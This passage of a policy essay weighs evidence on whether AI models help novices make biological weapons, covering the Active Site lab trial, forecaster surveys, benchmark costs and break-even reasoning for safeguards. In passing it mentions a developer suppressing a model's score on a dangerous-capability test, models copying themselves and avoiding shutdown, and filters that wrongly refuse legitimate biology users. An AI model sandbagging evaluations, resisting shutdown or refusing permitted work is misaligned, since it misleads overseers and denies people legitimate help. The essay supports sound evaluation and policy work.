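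The best real example comes from the forecasts that Parry and colleagues collected before the Active Site results were known. The 77 forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. They also said how various trial results would change that estimate. When 65 of them answered again after seeing the result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the estimates moved closer together.

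The forecasters also considered a future trial in which 25% of people with AI finished the core tasks, compared with 5% of those without it. That result would raise their median risk estimate from 0.3% to 0.7%. A fivefold gain in the laboratory would therefore only about double the estimated risk, so the forecasters partly discount the laboratory result, by an amount that can be measured. The discount may be smaller than this suggests, because the forecast includes laboratory accidents, which helping novices would hardly affect. If accidents made up half of the original 0.3%, the risk from other causes would have to rise from 0.15% to 0.55%, more than threefold.

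An earlier survey makes these answers look less reliable. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked 46 experts for the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths. Their median estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% if models reached certain capabilities, one of which was matching a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test. A laboratory trial is stronger evidence than a written test, yet the written test seems to have moved people's estimates further. The two surveys asked different people about different conditions, so the gap may mean little, but it could also mean that people are poor at predicting how evidence will affect them.

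Recording experts' estimates in advance still helps, because it makes later changes visible. Models have since outscored every specialist who took the Virology Capabilities Test. An expert who said 1.5% in advance and now says 0.3% should explain the change. One good explanation is that the Active Site trial gave reason to think written scores had exaggerated what novices could do.

Advance commitments may not bring the two sides much closer, though. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 project on a broader subject, the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants spent eight weeks looking for questions whose answers would change their minds, mostly ones that events would settle by 2030. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that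 AI systems had dangerous abilities such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics said that real demonstrations would change their views more than theory did, and the concerned group said that years without such a finding would reassure them.

Yet answering one of the best questions would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups, or roughly 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points for a typical pair. By the end, the median sceptic put the chance of catastrophe at 0.12% and the median concerned participant put it at 20%. Both groups could sincerely name evidence that would shift their views, but no single result available by 2030 would shift them much.

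### Harder tests each time a model passes

People who run these tests complain that critics always ask for a harder one. When models answered textbook questions, critics asked for problems that needed practical experience, and when models solved those, critics asked for laboratory work. After a successful laboratory trial, critics might say that the participants were the wrong people or that the researchers had supplied the materials.

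The record so far mostly supports critics who said that a high test score was not enough to show misuse capability, because the early tests were too easy. According to Transformer, leading models were already getting nearly perfect scores on two of the most common biology benchmarks in 2023, yet models from that summer gave RAND's teams no significant advantage. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, but the Active Site trial that summer found no significant gain on its main measure.

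Asking for a harder test is unreasonable if the critic gives the reason for it only after seeing the result. *Propaganda or Science* called for a comparison with the internet in 2023, before any large controlled study existed, so its author could not be accused of inventing the requirement to dismiss an unwelcome result. A critic who accepted novices as the right participants in 2025, but decides after a positive trial in 2027 that only experts matter, has a weaker case. It is also unreasonable to ask for a test that nobody could run, because then only real harm would count as evidence.

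Casper and colleagues stress the critics' motives. They compare calls for more evidence with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' campaigns of delay, and report that a 2024 article on evidence-based AI policy did not disclose the company ties of five of its seventeen authors. Motives are a reason to check an argument carefully, but they do not show that a test was hard enough. Bommasani and colleagues use the same two industries as examples but say they are not suggesting that AI companies have the same motives.

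People who are alarmed by the demonstrations can also change what evidence they would accept. Researchers have explained Active Site's null result by saying that the models were old, that the participants had not learned to use them well and that eight weeks was too short. Each explanation is plausible, and Rodriguez and colleagues have evidence for the first. But anyone who offers all three should say now which models, participants and length of trial would lead them to accept the next null result as evidence.

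### The cost and timing of better evidence

The most practical version of the defenders' argument is that good trials are too slow to provide evidence about each new model. In 2026, SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* set out four levels of evidence about AI and biological weapons, from weakest to strongest:

- theoretical arguments
- evaluations run on a computer, from multiple-choice tests to long tasks for AI agents
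- uplift studies in a real laboratory
- actual attacks and near misses.

SecureBio compares the second level to testing a drug on cells in a dish, which is less convincing than a clinical trial but much cheaper and faster. It estimates that a new benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a large enough uplift study costs millions. Once the benchmark exists, testers can run it on every new model for a fraction of the original cost.

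According to the defence, critics are right that nobody understands well how scores relate to harm, that answers can leak into training data, and that a company could hold down its model's score on a test of a dangerous capability while the capability itself kept growing. Individual transcripts have no level of their own in its ranking of evidence and serve as a way to communicate better evidence. Its main objection is to people who reject evaluations altogether, because they demand evidence of a quality that the field can't produce as fast as companies release models.

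SecureBio builds such tests, so it has an interest in this conclusion. A test that every model passes is also uninformative, however cheap it is. But the point about timing is sound, and people who run laboratory trials agree with it.

Luca Righetti, a senior author of the Active Site trial, drew five lessons from it for METR, the first being that such trials take too long to fit companies' schedules. A developer often has only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The trial took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out during its eight weeks in the laboratory. The results appeared about six months after the last session. When a model is released, a critic can therefore say that no laboratory trial has tested it.

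Righetti thinks money is a smaller obstacle than people assume. The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. By his figures, the Virology Capabilities Test cost an estimated $0.4 million and LAB-Bench cost $2.9 million, well above SecureBio's range for a benchmark. Models also tend to overtake the experts on a new benchmark within months, so the benchmark is useful only briefly. He says people who can organise a long study well are scarcer than money.

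A more conclusive trial would cost more. At the completion rate the researchers saw, a trial would need roughly 600 people, about four times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. That would cost nearly $8 million if spending rose in proportion to the number of people, but the real figure should be lower because most costs are fixed.

Righetti proposes running trials about twice a year, or even continuously, with new participants joining as new models appear. Companies could fund the trials jointly, or government institutes could run them. Between trials, developers would rely on benchmarks, and each trial would show how far to trust the benchmarks. SecureBio similarly suggests that if participants failed because a model gave bad advice about a particular step, testers could write questions about that step and ask them of every later model.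 Rodriguez and colleagues made an early attempt at this in their reanalysis, which put the old trial's difficult decisions to newer models.

The plan depends on being able to reverse a release. If a trial shows that a closed model helps novices more than expected, the developer can tighten its safeguards a few months late, which may be tolerable when attacks are rare. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so its trial would have to come before release. Righetti also wants developers to build and test safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because a good classifier can take months to develop.

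### Why an incident may not settle the matter

Waiting for harm would be a poor way to learn, even for someone willing to accept it, because deliberate epidemics are so rare that we learn very little from their absence. Righetti's risk model puts the yearly chance of one at about 0.16% without AI and 1.1% with a highly capable system. If the higher figure were true, the chance of seeing no such epidemic in ten years would still be about 90%, compared with about 98% if the lower one were true. Someone who initially gave the higher figure a 10% chance of being true would lower that only to about 9% after ten years without a deliberate epidemic.

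An epidemic would be stronger evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 6.6, but it would raise that 10% only to about 42%. Investigators would still have to show that somebody caused the outbreak deliberately, that the attacker used AI, and that the attack would have failed without it. SecureBio expects this last point to be very hard to prove, because the first people to succeed with AI's help will probably be those who could almost have done it alone. It notes that the investigations of the 2001 anthrax letters and of Aum Shinrikyo took years. The ricin case in Gujarat has already led to a dispute over AI's role.

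Chat records might show what an attacker asked, but not what he would have done with a search engine. Epidemiologists face the same problem when a smoker gets lung cancer, and they use the results of studies that compare groups. If AI multiplies the success rate of a certain kind of attacker by r, then among those who succeed with AI, the share who needed it is at least:

1 − 1/r

At r = 1.42, the Active Site trial's estimate for a typical task, that share is at least 30%, and at r = 5 it is at least 80%. The formula gives a minimum because AI may also mislead some people who would have succeeded alone. r cannot be estimated from a single attack, so people who had dismissed every controlled trial would have no way to estimate how much AI had contributed.

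Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, which makes it hard to say whether lack of knowledge is what usually stops people. Cyberattacks, including failed ones, are so common that researchers can compare many cases. Waiting for real-world evidence is a more reasonable policy for ordinary hacking than for biology, because each incident does less damage and researchers can learn more from it.

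### When a discount changes the decision

Someone deciding on a safeguard doesn't need to know the exact risk, only whether it is above or below the point at which the safeguard pays for itself. If a safeguard costs C and would prevent a harm of size L that has probability p, it is worth having when p × L is greater than C. The break-even probability is therefore:

p = C ÷ L

A safeguard that costs $1 billion and would prevent a $100 billion harm is worth adopting if the probability of that harm is above 1%. Suppose a red team's report leads a government to put the probability at 5%, and critics then persuade it to lower the figure to 1.5%. The critics may be right to discount the report that much. But the expected benefit, which has fallen from $5 billion to $1.5 billion, is still more than the cost, so the government should still adopt the safeguard.

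The same discount would matter if the safeguard were less effective. If it had only a 50% chance of preventing the harm, the break-even point would rise to 2%, so the safeguard would be worth buying at an estimate of 5% but not at 1.5%. Arguing about a discount is worthwhile mainly when the break-even point lies between the two estimates, so people who disagree about the evidence could save time by checking that first.

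The same calculation can be used to estimate the value of a good trial. At 1.5%, the original safeguard has an expected net benefit of $0.5 billion. Suppose a trial would move the estimate to either 4% or 0.5%, with probabilities of 2/7 and 5/7 so that the average remains 1.5%. A government that bought the safeguard only after the higher result would expect a net benefit of about $0.86 billion (2/7 × $3 billion). The information is therefore worth up to about $360 million, or nearly 190 times what the Active Site trial cost. This figure excludes any harm that occurs while the government waits for the result. That possible harm is a reason to turn a reversible safeguard on first and remove it later if the trial is reassuring.

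Cheaper measures need less evidence to justify them. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which make developers register models, assess risks or report incidents. They accept that limited evidence can justify delaying a substantive rule, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, which produce the missing evidence. If a reporting rule cost $10 million and had a one in ten chance of leading to action that prevented the same $100 billion harm, it would break even if the probability of that harm were 0.1%.

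One objection is that process rules are a burden. Casper and colleagues reply that large developers have already promised to do much of what the rules require, though this reply is weaker for small developers that have made no such promises. Another objection is that process rules will lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the resulting information persuaded policymakers to act, and that evidence-based policy should work this way.

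### Losses large enough to justify anything

Critics rightly object that the break-even calculation can depend entirely on the size of the imagined harm and not on the evidence. If the harm is $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output, a $1 billion safeguard breaks even at a probability of 0.001%. Critics could discount an estimate of 5% a hundredfold, to 0.05%, and the safeguard would still be worth far more than it costs. No feasible test can distinguish a probability of 0.001% from one of 0.0001%, so testing could not show that the safeguard falls below break-even. Defenders of testing likewise object that critics who dismiss every demonstration give evidence no part in the decision.

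Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists quoted by Casper and colleagues, reject assigning a probability to the risk from artificial general intelligence because there are no past data with which to calibrate it. They conclude that policymakers should not act on speculative estimates. Their objection is weaker for biological weapons, where crime records and laboratory trials support some of the estimates. It is still fair for the others, such as the number of people who would try each year.

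A restriction that slows biological research might also cause very large losses, for example by delaying the vaccine for the next natural pandemic. If the death toll were large enough, even a tiny chance of this would outweigh the restriction's benefits. Anyone who counts remote catastrophes as a reason for restrictions must also count those that restrictions might cause. The relative probabilities of the two kinds of catastrophe then matter again, as does the evidence about them.

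The harm safeguards do to legitimate users is easier to see. If a million people ask a model about biology and one of them is planning an attack, a filter that stops 99% of attackers and wrongly refuses 1% of everyone else would turn away about 10,000 legitimate users to stop one attacker. Righetti expects developers to reduce such errors if they introduce safeguards early and learn from complaints. David Manheim, who founded a research group on long-term risks, told Transformer that developers should leave the microbiology of infectious diseases out of training data. He suspects the protection is worth the loss to research. But people working on treatments for infectious diseases would be among those who lose most, and adjusting a filter is far easier than retraining a model.

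A safeguard that breaks even may still be a poor use of money if something else would prevent more harm. Manheim also said that the "vast majority" of useful measures against biological risk have nothing to do with AI, and Batalis agreed. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, for instance, would hinder an attacker whether he had learned what to order from a chatbot, a textbook or a doctorate. A government can support screening without deciding how much to discount any test of an AI model. When Transformer surveyed the dispute in early 2026, no American rule required screening, although two senators had just introduced a bill that would.
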